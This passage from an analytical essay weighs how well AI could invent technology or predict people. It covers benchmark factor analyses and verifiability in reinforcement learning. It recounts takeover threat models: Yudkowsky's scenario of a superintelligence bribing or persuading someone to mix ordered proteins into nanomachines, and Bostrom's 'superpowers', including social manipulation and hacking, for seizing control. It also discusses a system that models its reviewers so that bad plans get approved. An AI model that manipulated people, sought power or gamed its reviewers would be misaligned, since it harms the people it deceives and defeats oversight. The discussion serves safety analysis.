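The sharpest disagreement about how far invention can go without experiments concerns molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building machines that assemble things molecule by molecule. The engineer Eric Drexler first championed the idea. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky describes how a superintelligence might build such machines. It could email DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribe or persuade someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture would form a microscopic factory, which would then build stronger machines. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, but says he has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2.

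In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book about the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that such machines are possible. Algae are already solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they can double their number in less than a day. Evolution also left many designs untried, because it has trouble making several changes at once. If a useful structure needs five genes, and each occurs independently in 10% of a population, only one organism in 100,000 has all five, whereas an engineer can put them all in together. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the forces holding folded proteins in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, so sturdier machines should be possible.

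Algae show that self-copying machines are possible, but they don't show that anyone can design better ones. When the charity evaluator GiveWell wrote *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, it found no consensus on whether the technology was feasible and little explicit academic work on it.

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of scientists who set out in the early 2000s to build structures out of diamond. They hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Their first step was to use a tool to press a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface, then pull the tool away without removing the atoms.

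In one set of simulations, with germanium atoms at the tip of the tool, the carbon pair bonded to the surface readily but came off again with the tool four times out of five. A later paper reported that the pair stayed on the surface every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal finds this surprising, because leaving the pair behind takes more energy than ripping it up. Without an experiment, nobody could be sure which simulation was right.

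Only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. After ten months it had a few blurry microscope images of a diamond surface and had moved no atoms. Part of the trouble was repairing the microscope's tip. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. The team changed to silicon, where it operated an atomic-scale switch by mechanical force. titotal thinks theorists easily miss problems like the one with the tip.

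titotal learned why the work stopped by emailing Moriarty, because the collaboration's list of publications contained only theory and simulation and its website said little about how the experiments had gone. An AI system that had read the whole website would have had the detailed designs but no explanation of why the work stopped. When failed experiments go unpublished, the written record of technology lacks the information inventors most need.

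titotal guesses that at the current rate of research such nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if they ever arrive. Some readers replied that this says little about a superintelligence. One of them would have been more impressed by a physical obstacle, for instance a proof that the necessary reactions use more energy than so small a machine could store. The project was also short of money, and Yudkowsky's route starts from proteins, which chemists can already make. The failure shows that simulation was not enough for one small group of people working on diamond. It leaves open how many experiments a much better reasoner would need, or whether it would choose diamond at all.

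### How far thought can replace trials

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives a theoretical reason why the number could be small. One bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out up to half of the possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty well-chosen bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from a million, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A few seconds of video contain far more than twenty bits.

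But those bits help only if the hypotheses predict different things. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses A and B change as follows when data arrive:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the data if A is true) / (chance of the data if B is true)

If A and B are two accounts of how a germanium tip behaves, and both fit all the published evidence equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Thinking for longer can't create a difference in fit, though it may reveal one that people overlooked. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, an essay against Yudkowsky's scenario, argues that most of what an AI system would need to know is specific to nanomachines, and that unrelated experiments won't supply it.

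Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a superintelligence would have to run some physical tests. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they suggest the AI could save time by finding a quicker test that is just as reliable, running many unreliable tests in parallel, or doing several tests at once and untangling the results afterwards.

Testing candidates in groups can save many trials. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 additives makes a plastic harden. Testing them one by one could take 999 trials. A chemist can instead number the additives in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten batches. The first batch contains every additive whose first digit is 1, the second contains every additive whose second digit is 1, and so on. She writes down, in order, 1 for each batch that hardens and 0 for each that doesn't, which gives her the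 binary number of the right additive. She can run all ten batches on the same afternoon. However, this method fails if two additives cancel each other out, and she may need to run experiments to find out whether they do.

Faster thinking alone saves much less time. Suppose an invention takes people ten years, six of them spent thinking and four waiting for experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, which would cut the six years to about five hours. The four years of waiting would remain unless the system also needed fewer or shorter experiments. A contributor to the newsletter Understanding AI argues that a million fast AI systems could design a rocket much sooner than people could, but that somebody would still have to build and test it.

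Simulation could replace some of the waiting, as it did for the stent, but it is less dependable for new chemistry. With some accurate methods for calculating how molecules behave, the computing required grows with the seventh power of the number of atoms, so a molecule ten times as large takes ten million times as much. Chemists therefore use approximations that need less computing and check them against experiments. An AI system can learn better approximations from existing results, but it has no results to check them against for unfamiliar molecules. AlphaFold 2 had a large archive of protein structures that laboratories had already measured, so its success is stronger evidence of what AI can do with such a record than of what it can do without one.

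The best reply is that an inventor can use only parts whose behaviour she can calculate, as engineers do to avoid chaos. A superintelligence might find such parts where people haven't looked, which could make many experiments unnecessary. It could avoid all experiments only if those parts were enough for the whole machine and it knew this before anyone had built one. Nobody has given much reason to expect that, so the sceptics seem to be right to doubt that it could design a whole new kind of machine in one attempt. It is much less clear whether the experiments would take months or decades.

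### Influencing many people and predicting one

Influencing people often takes only a rough model of them. Suppose a charity writes to strangers who each have a 1% chance of donating, and it can't tell likely donors from unlikely ones. After *n* letters, if the recipients decide independently, the chance of at least one donation is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 95% for 300 letters. Yet for any named recipient, the charity can do no better than say 1%. It can also improve without understanding anyone. If a second version of the letter persuades 2% instead of 1%, sending about 1,200 copies of each is enough for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. The charity can then keep the better letter without knowing why it works.

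Engineers can't find a working bridge design by building 300 bridges across a river and seeing which one stands. Yudkowsky similarly says in *AGI Ruin* that letting a system fail a million times at building nanotechnology would be too expensive a way to train it. In his scenario, the AI system needs a person to mix the proteins, and if one refuses, it can ask another. But if the proteins don't assemble into a working factory, persuading more people won't help.

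But this is mainly a difference between tasks that allow easy retries and tasks that don't, and both predicting people and inventing technology include some of each. A diplomat who needs one particular president's signature can't try 300 other people instead, while a drug company can test thousands of compounds in dishes and keep what works. A bridge designer can also make do with a rough model by making the bridge several times stronger than her calculations require. Retries with people are easy only while failures go unnoticed, since people who see through a manipulation can warn others. The argument is a good reason to expect AI to influence crowds early, but not to expect it to predict accurately what one particular person will do.

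### Gaps in the record and good simulators

The written record is also less complete than it looks, because it contains what people say more than what they do in private. The German survey behind Holtdirk and colleagues' experiment recorded the votes that people reported to interviewers, and a language model trained on such reports learns to predict what people report. Some private conduct is recorded in diaries, court files and anonymous forums. Shops and phone companies also have records of what people do, but most of these aren't public. A model has much more information about someone who has posted online every day for ten years than about someone who never writes anything down, whose behavior it has to predict from what similar people usually do.

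There is also no record of how people respond to a tax that no government has levied. An AI model can extrapolate from similar taxes, as an engineer does from similar machines, but both may need a trial to check their predictions.

Some engineering needs no record. An AI system can test a program as soon as it writes it, because the program runs on the same kind of computer as the system. Yudkowsky and Soares mention AI systems that learned to control robots, in some cases purely in simulation. Where a simulator is this good, an AI system can produce its own data, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. The view is plausible only for technology that nobody can yet simulate reliably, which excludes most software and a good deal of mechanical design.

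### What the view predicts

If AI's ability to predict people depends mainly on the written record, it should do best when they and others like them have written a great deal, and noticeably worse on private behavior and on people who write little. A richer record shouldn't give AI much of a lead over the best human forecasters, even on people who write constantly, if those forecasters are already close to the limit set by irreducible error.

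The view also predicts that, in fields without a good simulator, better AI will shorten design time but hardly reduce the number of physical trials needed for each new device. Someone who thinks general ability carries over to every task should expect that number to fall steadily as AI improves.

This view differs from the view that AI first masters whatever people can check on how soon AI will be good at explaining people's motives. People write a great deal about why a friend stopped calling or a marriage ended, but nobody can quickly establish the true reason. AI should therefore become good at such explanations early if a rich record matters most, but late if a reliable check does.

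Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests making claims about invention more precise by choosing one specific technology, stating what the AI systems can do and what equipment they have, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. The Nanofactory Collaboration's first step would suit this method well. Someone who holds the view could state in advance how many laboratory trials an AI system would need, given all the published theory, before a pair of carbon atoms stayed on the diamond, and how much that number would fall with a more capable system.

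## The view that general ability reaches every task

Some people expect that number of trials to fall steeply as AI improves, and AI's errors in predicting people to shrink at about the same time. They think a system that is good enough at learning and reasoning can apply that ability to any subject. They expect no weakness to last long once a system has this general ability, even if AI improves at some tasks faster than at others.

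### Bostrom's superpowers

The best-known version comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers what abilities would let an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists his six "superpowers" as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Intelligence amplification, in which the system improves its own intelligence, requires self-modelling. Social manipulation requires human modelling, and technology research requires engineering design. Bostrom counts a system as having a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world's civilisation.

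Bostrom accepts that an AI system's skills may be very uneven. But he argues that a system good enough at intelligence amplification can build whatever abilities it lacks, including "empathy, political acumen, and any other powers stereotypically wanting in computer-like personalities". Suppose an AI system writes excellent AI programs but can't tell a bored customer from an angry one. It could collect recordings of customers, train a second program on them and make that program part of itself. In his scenario, researchers build a "seed AI" that helps to improve itself. Once it does most of that work, its intelligence rises very quickly, and it may acquire all the superpowers it didn't already have.

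The weak point in the customer example is the recordings. A better design lets a system learn more from the observations it has but can't supply observations that nobody has made. Bostrom's argument is therefore more convincing for weaknesses in reasoning than for gaps in information.

Bostrom also argues from human history that people dominate other animals because a fairly small increase in mental ability made them better at passing on culture, so a much larger increase should bring extreme power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that brains had already grown far more in size and complexity before humans appeared, without any such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks whether the gap between an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. A member of the reading group doubted that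 general intelligence made people better at passing on culture, and asked whether a specific improvement in storing and communicating information did so instead. If so, better ways of storing and sharing knowledge may matter more than individual cleverness, and AI would gain most in subjects where people have already recorded a lot.

### What experts do

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala draws on psychologists' research on human experts, who recognise familiar situations and mentally simulate unfamiliar ones. A firefighter who sees an ordinary garage fire knows at once what to do. If someone is trapped in an awkward place, the firefighter imagines attaching a rescue harness at different points and considers whether each would put a dangerous force on the person's body. People use both skills in many subjects, so an AI system that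 was better at both could do better at predicting people and designing machines.

Human mental simulations usually have no more than about three causes and six steps. Sotala describes a professor who used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. He was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive plants than it had promised. A computer model can include thousands of variables, and a modeller can add the government's caution to the next version.

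A larger simulation can also include possibilities that people overlook. One question in a forecasting tournament was whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a sign of poisoning. A superforecaster noticed that this could come about in several ways. Israel might have poisoned him, Palestinian enemies might have done so, or someone might have contaminated the remains after his death. If three such possibilities each had an independent chance of 10%, the chance of at least one would be

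1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

whereas a forecaster who thought of only one would say 10%. Sotala suggests that an AI system could research each possibility in a separate process and combine the results.

He accepts that noise and complexity limit prediction, but he doubts that people are close to the limit. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the tournament's other forecasters did 100 days ahead. At least some of them spent only a few hours a day on it, so he infers that they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others. This is good evidence against the idea that each gain in accuracy takes exponentially more work. But it compares only people, so it shows that ordinary forecasters have room to improve without showing how much room superforecasters have.

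Sotala also reproduces the researcher James Shanteau's list of 24 occupations, sorted by whether experienced practitioners perform well. Weather forecasters, chess masters and grain inspectors do. Clinical psychologists, parole officers, personnel selectors and stockbrokers are among the twelve that don't, and nearly all of those twelve judge or predict people. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster repeats the same task and soon learns whether she was right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out. The difficulty of predicting people may not fully explain the split, since insurance analysts perform well and much of what they predict is what happens to people.

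A generally able AI system would get as little feedback as the parole officer, but it might still find patterns that she can't. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, and Sotala thinks the behaviour of individuals could become more predictable in a similar way. By the time he wrote, programs could use people's Facebook "likes" to profile their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could.

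### Chess and proteins as precedents

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, looks at what happened in chess after AI caught up with people. In 1968, the chess player David Levy bet AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the rematch a year later. Kasparov then argued that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, and still said so in 2017. By the essay's estimate, the human partner had become useless around 2013.

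Narayanan and Kapoor attribute machines' advantage at chess to speed, but the essay replies that a lack of speed didn't hold people back in predicting the shapes of proteins. By its figures, people had plateaued at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. They were already using computers, so AlphaFold outperformed scientists with tools, which is the kind of human performance Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

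Both cases show that human performance isn't a natural limit. How accurately a protein's shape can be predicted depends on the protein and the available data, and there was never much reason to expect that human researchers had already reached that limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the case of chess, but in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they expect "relatively few" real-world tasks to be like it. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human ability: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. A machine can remove a computational limit by calculating more, but more calculation may do little for medical researchers who have to run a trial to find out what a drug does in patients.

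It can be hard to tell in advance which kind of limit applies. Protein shapes might have seemed impossible to predict without more knowledge, until AlphaFold predicted many of them from the archive of shapes that laboratories had measured.

Examples like these can't show how common such tasks are. People remember chess and proteins because AI's success was spectacular, and nobody keeps a list of tasks at which AI matched the experts and then stopped improving. Both examples also had plenty of clear answers for AI to learn from, which many predictions about people don't.

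### Engineering without modelling people

If ability is general, it should be difficult to build an AI that is brilliant at engineering but knows almost nothing about people. Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" would be such an AI. ("Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks on request.) The behaviorist genie's builders would prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than a list of approved models allows. For example, it might know how many passengers reach a station each hour without having any model of what a passenger wants.

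Arbital describes two broad ways to build an AI that models people only in approved ways. The system could have an internal check that detects when a problem starts to involve minds and switches to an approved model. Alternatively, builders could use an algorithm they understand, keep the system from improving itself, and carefully limit what it can do. The check would have to catch every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model anything that people partly affect. If supervisors had to approve each new topic by hand, a system that tried to model some new aspect of people every second would need their constant attention. These precautions would be unnecessary if engineering skill normally came without any understanding of people, so the proposal assumes that a capable system will learn about people unless someone stops it.

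Kumar and Garrabrant's case for doing without human models, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, is mainly about safety. They compare a system that models its judges to a student who prepares for a test from past papers, so that her mark says less about how well she knows the subject. Suppose half of an AI system's transit plans are good, and the city's reviewers approve 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved plan is good is then

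0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 82%

If the system can predict what reviewers like, and 80% of its bad plans pass review, the figure falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%.

They also worry about programming mistakes. If someone accidentally reverses the sign of the goal, the system will pursue the opposite of what its builders intended, which is worse if the goal is about what people want than if it is about abstract puzzles. They also worry that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer. They don't regard these arguments as decisive, and much of their essay is about why human models are hard to avoid.

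A system without human models may not be very useful. Even a system that was superb at proving theorems or building molecules wouldn't obviously make the future better, because someone would still have to turn what people want into a task that requires no knowledge of them. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much of the work is specifying exactly what they want. Requirements also carry information about the people who wrote them, and Kumar and Garrabrant think this is true even of puzzles. Training data is another source of such information, though they expect a system trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Finally, the best way to do some tasks may be to copy aspects of human thinking that are hard to separate from information about what people want.

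Narrow engineering skill can exist without much skill at modelling people. AlphaFold predicts protein structures without modelling chemists, and a program can make a bracket lighter once an engineer has stated the load. But the engineer has already worked out what the client wants. A system that takes over the whole job, from a vague request to a finished product, has to work that out itself. Language models also learn about people and machines from the same text, so their developers would have to make a special effort to keep the two kinds of knowledge apart.

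### What benchmark scores have in common

Two skills can develop together but at different rates. Researchers look for general ability in language models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

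A correlation of 0.73 is high, but it means that a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for only about half of the variance in ranks on another (0.73 squared is about 0.53). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a common element of about the same size using a different method. It calculated the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum captured about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive, so a higher score on any benchmark counted as a sign of more ability.

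The next-best sum was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored highly on it if they were good at working through tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on each of twelve benchmarks, counting a model with two settings for how long it reasons as two configurations. Zhu used factor analysis, which infers hidden abilities, called factors, from the way scores vary together. In a three-factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. A similar analysis of 156 models and ten benchmarks, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation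 of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the total variance. The paper warns that many benchmarks may be measuring the same thing.

Some of this agreement may only reflect the passage of time. Among children of different ages, taller children tend to know more words because they are older. Newer models may likewise do better at everything because their developers have worked on everything. Zhu found that the main factor closely followed release date. Removing the trend over time from every benchmark reduced the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. That is still a large share, but the sample was too small to show how much of the original share depends on time. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from −5 to 33 percentage points.

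Zhu also tried to predict scores on each of four benchmarks of paid work or similar tasks from scores on the other eleven. With the linear methods that fitted best, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance, and a summary that used three factors accounted for 81%. With methods based on decision trees, however, the simple average did better than the three factors. A single number therefore accounts for much of the difference between models on these benchmarks, though probably not all of it.

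The number of factors researchers find depends partly on what they test. Zhu mentions earlier studies that found three and eight factors, and the *ADELE technical blog*, which is about evaluating AI, suggests that such conflicts arise when the tests don't cover enough kinds of ability. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long texts, following instructions and various kinds of paid work. They don't include predicting what people do in private or inventing a machine that works on a new principle. τ²-Bench, which tests conversational agents, comes closest to dealing with people. It stood apart from the other three work benchmarks when Zhu grouped the tests by similarity, but one benchmark is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

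### How large gaps can remain

Even a perfect correlation between two tasks would allow a large gap between them. Epoch AI puts models on one scale of general ability and fits a separate curve to each benchmark, which shows the score to expect at each level of ability. Suppose that a model with ability *a* has an expected score, on a benchmark of difficulty *d*, of

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)/5))

| Ability | Score when difficulty is 140 | Score when difficulty is 160 |
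|---|---|---|
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 170 | nearly 100% | 88% |

A single ability determines both scores, so the two benchmarks always rank models in the same order. But a model with an ability of 150 does very well on the easier one and fails most of the harder one. If ability rises by 10 points a year, models will reach 88% on the harder benchmark two years after they reach it on the easier one. The delay would be twelve years if the harder benchmark had a difficulty of 260, so a strong common factor is compatible with both short and long delays.

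Factor analysis can't reveal such delays, because researchers usually start by putting all benchmarks on the same scale. Zhu rescaled every benchmark to have the same average and spread, which removes any difference in their average difficulty. The data covered only AI models, so the analysis also can't show whether AI is ahead of people on one task and behind them on another. Where irreducible error is large, a curve may level off well below a perfect score, however much ability increases.

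The size of a gap is also hard to interpret. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in capability, or the opposite. A difference between 88% and 12% doesn't show how much more a system would have to learn.

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the common factor. In what it calls a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.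 It thinks the money developers spend on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though such training might carry over to other tasks.

One way to find out would be to test models on unusual tasks that weren't in their training data and check whether the scores still follow general ability. But outsiders don't know what that data contains, so they can't easily identify such tasks.

If the world is contingent, AI can still improve at everything, but only for as long as developers keep making a specialised effort for each skill. Bostrom's argument could still apply, because an AI system that did the developers' work could make that effort itself. But the work includes finding training data and a way to score the system's attempts, and for a skill like explaining why a marriage ended, there may be no reliable way to score them.

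## The view that difficulty depends on how well answers can be checked

The fourth view holds that a task's difficulty for AI depends more on how well answers can be checked than on the task's subject. Its holders expect AI to master checkable tasks first, meaning tasks on which someone can judge an answer right or wrong quickly, cheaply and reliably. Even tasks about people differ in this respect. A news site can find out within minutes which of two headlines more readers click, but nobody can reliably score an explanation of why a marriage ended.

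### Learning from scored attempts

The view comes from how reinforcement learning works. Training strengthens whatever led to high scores, and the cycle then repeats with the changed model.

Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. A common training method subtracts this average from each score, which leaves 0.75 for the right answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones. It then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

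This takes a great many attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths for 200 rounds, with 512 problems a round and 16 attempts at each problem, or about 1.6 million attempts. A program can easily check that many answers against an answer key. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need about 137 working years. Several experts could share the work, but the rounds must run in sequence because each starts from the model the last one produced. If every score took ten years to arrive, 200 rounds would take 2,000 years.

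The scores also have to be reliable. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict at random with chance *e*, so that it passes right answers at a rate of 1 − *e* and wrong ones at a rate of *e*. For the expected difference between the two pass rates to reach twice its standard error, the checker has to score about

8*e*(1 − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)²

answers of each kind. That is one or two if it errs 10% of the time, but 48 if it errs 40% of the time. Random errors make learning more expensive. Consistent errors are worse, because with more attempts the model only gets better at exploiting them.

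In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a fixed rule scores the model's answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists maths, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable subjects for this method.

### Wei's and Karpathy's versions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five conditions for easy verification: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He believes AI will solve every solvable problem that meets these conditions within a few years.

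The "asymmetry" is that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. The five conditions don't require this. For training, the check has to take little work, but it needn't take less work than the task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, takes about as much work as adding them, but a computer can still do it instantly. Wei's example of the opposite extreme from sudoku is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. Preparation can also make a task easier to check, for example by writing thorough tests for a program, which let a computer score any number of attempts at it.

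As evidence, Wei points out that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check, and that AI has solved them so far. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because it leaves few well-known tests of how AI does at tasks that are hard to check. The benchmark record supports the claim that AI solves checkable tasks quickly, but it is little evidence about the others.

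In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy (2025) argues that in the 1980s the best clue to which jobs computers would change was whether someone could write down exact rules for the work, as with bookkeeping. For AI, he says, the best clue is whether someone can verify the result. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says that the model needs somewhere to practise where it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Without that, a skill has to come from imitation or, "fingers crossed", from what the model learned on other tasks.

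In a talk the following year, Karpathy (2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*) said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and gave more weight to what developers choose to train on. He gives the example of a leading model that can rework a program of 100,000 lines but advises someone to walk to a car wash because it is only 50 metres away. Anyone can check that answer, so checkability alone doesn't explain the mistake. Adding developers' choices makes the view more believable but harder to test, since whenever AI does badly at a checkable task, a supporter can say that developers neglected it.

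### People and things, quick and slow

Both kinds of subject include tasks that are quick to check and tasks that are slow to check.

| | About people | About things |
|---|---|---|
| Quick to check | Which advertisement a visitor will click | Writing a program that must pass a set of tests |
| Slow to check | How a child's life will have turned out at thirty | How a reactor will behave after forty years |

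If difficulty depends on how well answers can be checked, AI should master the top row well before the bottom row, and the column should make little difference. If people stay harder to model, AI should instead be slower to master the left column. Karpathy's list of tasks on which AI has progressed rapidly includes maths, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos, which a company can measure as soon as it changes its recommendations.

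A quick check doesn't make people predictable. Where irreducible error is large, fast feedback gets AI to the ceiling early without raising it.

Irreducible error also makes the score noisy. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 60% gets a worse Brier score than a forecast of 40% in the 40% of cases where the event doesn't happen. A single outcome is therefore no better at showing which forecast was more accurate than the checker that errs 40% of the time. If irreducible error is large in human affairs, AI should therefore learn slowly from predictions about people, even when the results come in quickly.

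Developers can avoid some of the long wait for answers in the bottom row by using past cases. To train a model to predict how children's lives turn out, they can use childhood records of people who are now thirty. They can also use elections and other past events, provided that the model's training text doesn't reveal the results. Forecasts of these events can be scored against what happened, without anyone having to agree about taste. But the supply of past cases is limited, and conditions have changed since. Today's children will look for different jobs from their parents, and a new type of reactor has no forty-year-old examples. Engineers can age a sample of steel faster with stronger radiation, but then they have to show that the effects are similar to those of slow ageing.

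### Tasks with no agreed check

Some questions stay unanswered however long people wait. Two philosophers who disagree about whether a long, dull life is better than a short, happy one may agree on every fact about both lives. The computer scientist Wei Dai has long worried that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy, partly because nobody understands well how people recognise good philosophical reasoning.

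Such a dispute fails the first of Jason Wei's conditions, that everyone agrees what a good solution is. It also fails the fourth, that the check closely tracks the quality of the solution, because nobody can measure this without agreeing on what quality is. A developer could train a model to imitate philosophers, but it would learn their mistakes as well as their insights. Rewarding arguments that readers find convincing would teach it to persuade, whether or not its conclusions were true. A program can verify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but most lasting disputes in philosophy are about the premises.

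Choosing which research question matters is a milder case. The chosen project eventually produces results, but a failed project may still have been the best choice at the time, and nobody sees what the rejected projects would have found. In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Yongjun Zhang (2026) describes a set of AI tools that takes a social science project from first idea to submission. The tools can confirm that a reference exists by looking it up in the researcher's own library and then in public databases. To check a research question, however, they rely only on the opinions of five AI agents, which rate it in roles such as theorist and journal editor.

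Zhang concludes that AI agents are fast and thorough but struggle with theoretical originality and with the unwritten knowledge of a field. He offers this as a conceptual framework rather than an empirical test. A lack of unwritten knowledge would hold AI back even if every answer to a research question could be scored, so it is a separate obstacle from the difficulty of checking answers.

### Whether skill carries over

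AI could improve at tasks whose answers nobody can check if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to them. Skills do carry over between checkable tasks. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), researchers gave a model further training only on puzzles, and the share of very hard maths problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Training on social tasks can also improve non-social skills. *MARO* (2026) reports that training models on social interaction typically raised their scores in maths and in following instructions by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

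Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how training transfers to open-ended conversation, which has no answer key. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on maths problems, with a rule that checked its final answers. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests, with replies scored as a whole by a reward model, a model that has learned from people's preferences.

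| Further training | Maths test | Conversation test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Maths with checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

The conversation score is the share of comparisons, adjusted for length, in which an AI judge preferred the model's reply. Training on maths with checked answers raised this score by less than half as much as chat training did. More checkable practice may not help, since a model that other researchers trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3%. The test may favour the reward model, because both measure which replies a judge prefers, but the gap remained on a second test that discounted length and formatting.

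The maths results don't fit well with Wei and Karpathy's view. Chat training raised the maths score almost as much as maths training did, although nobody had checked the answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned something about correct reasoning. Maths training, which used checked answers, still did slightly better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7%.

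Training on checkable tasks can also make a model worse at others. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, a Qwen and a Gemma, on the same maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. The researchers think that training changes which strategies a model prefers. Suppose that on some new task a model chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that its maths training favoured A and B equally. In an idealised version of their theory, C disappears while A and B keep their proportions, so B's share becomes

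0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 37.5%

If only strategy B works on the new task, and it always works, success rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only C works, success falls from 20% to zero. Real training is less drastic. Over 240 questions, the Qwen model went from using an average of 3.24 different strategies per question to 2.66.

These experiments found real but uneven transfer, and they used small models and brief training. None tested anything like settling a philosophical dispute or explaining someone's motives. They do support the claim that subject is the wrong way to separate easy tasks from hard ones, since practice with people helped with maths and practice with maths helped with conversation.

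### Grading by written criteria

Where no rule can check an answer, a model can grade it against written criteria. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a small model compare pairs of its own stories, on the principle that recognising a better story is easier than writing one. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. Taste is therefore a noisy but usable check, and creative work, which Karpathy had listed among the tasks that lag, may not lag for long. Grading of this kind can also help on other tasks. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), training on criteria from scientific documents improved results on separate science tests and, by less, on maths tests.

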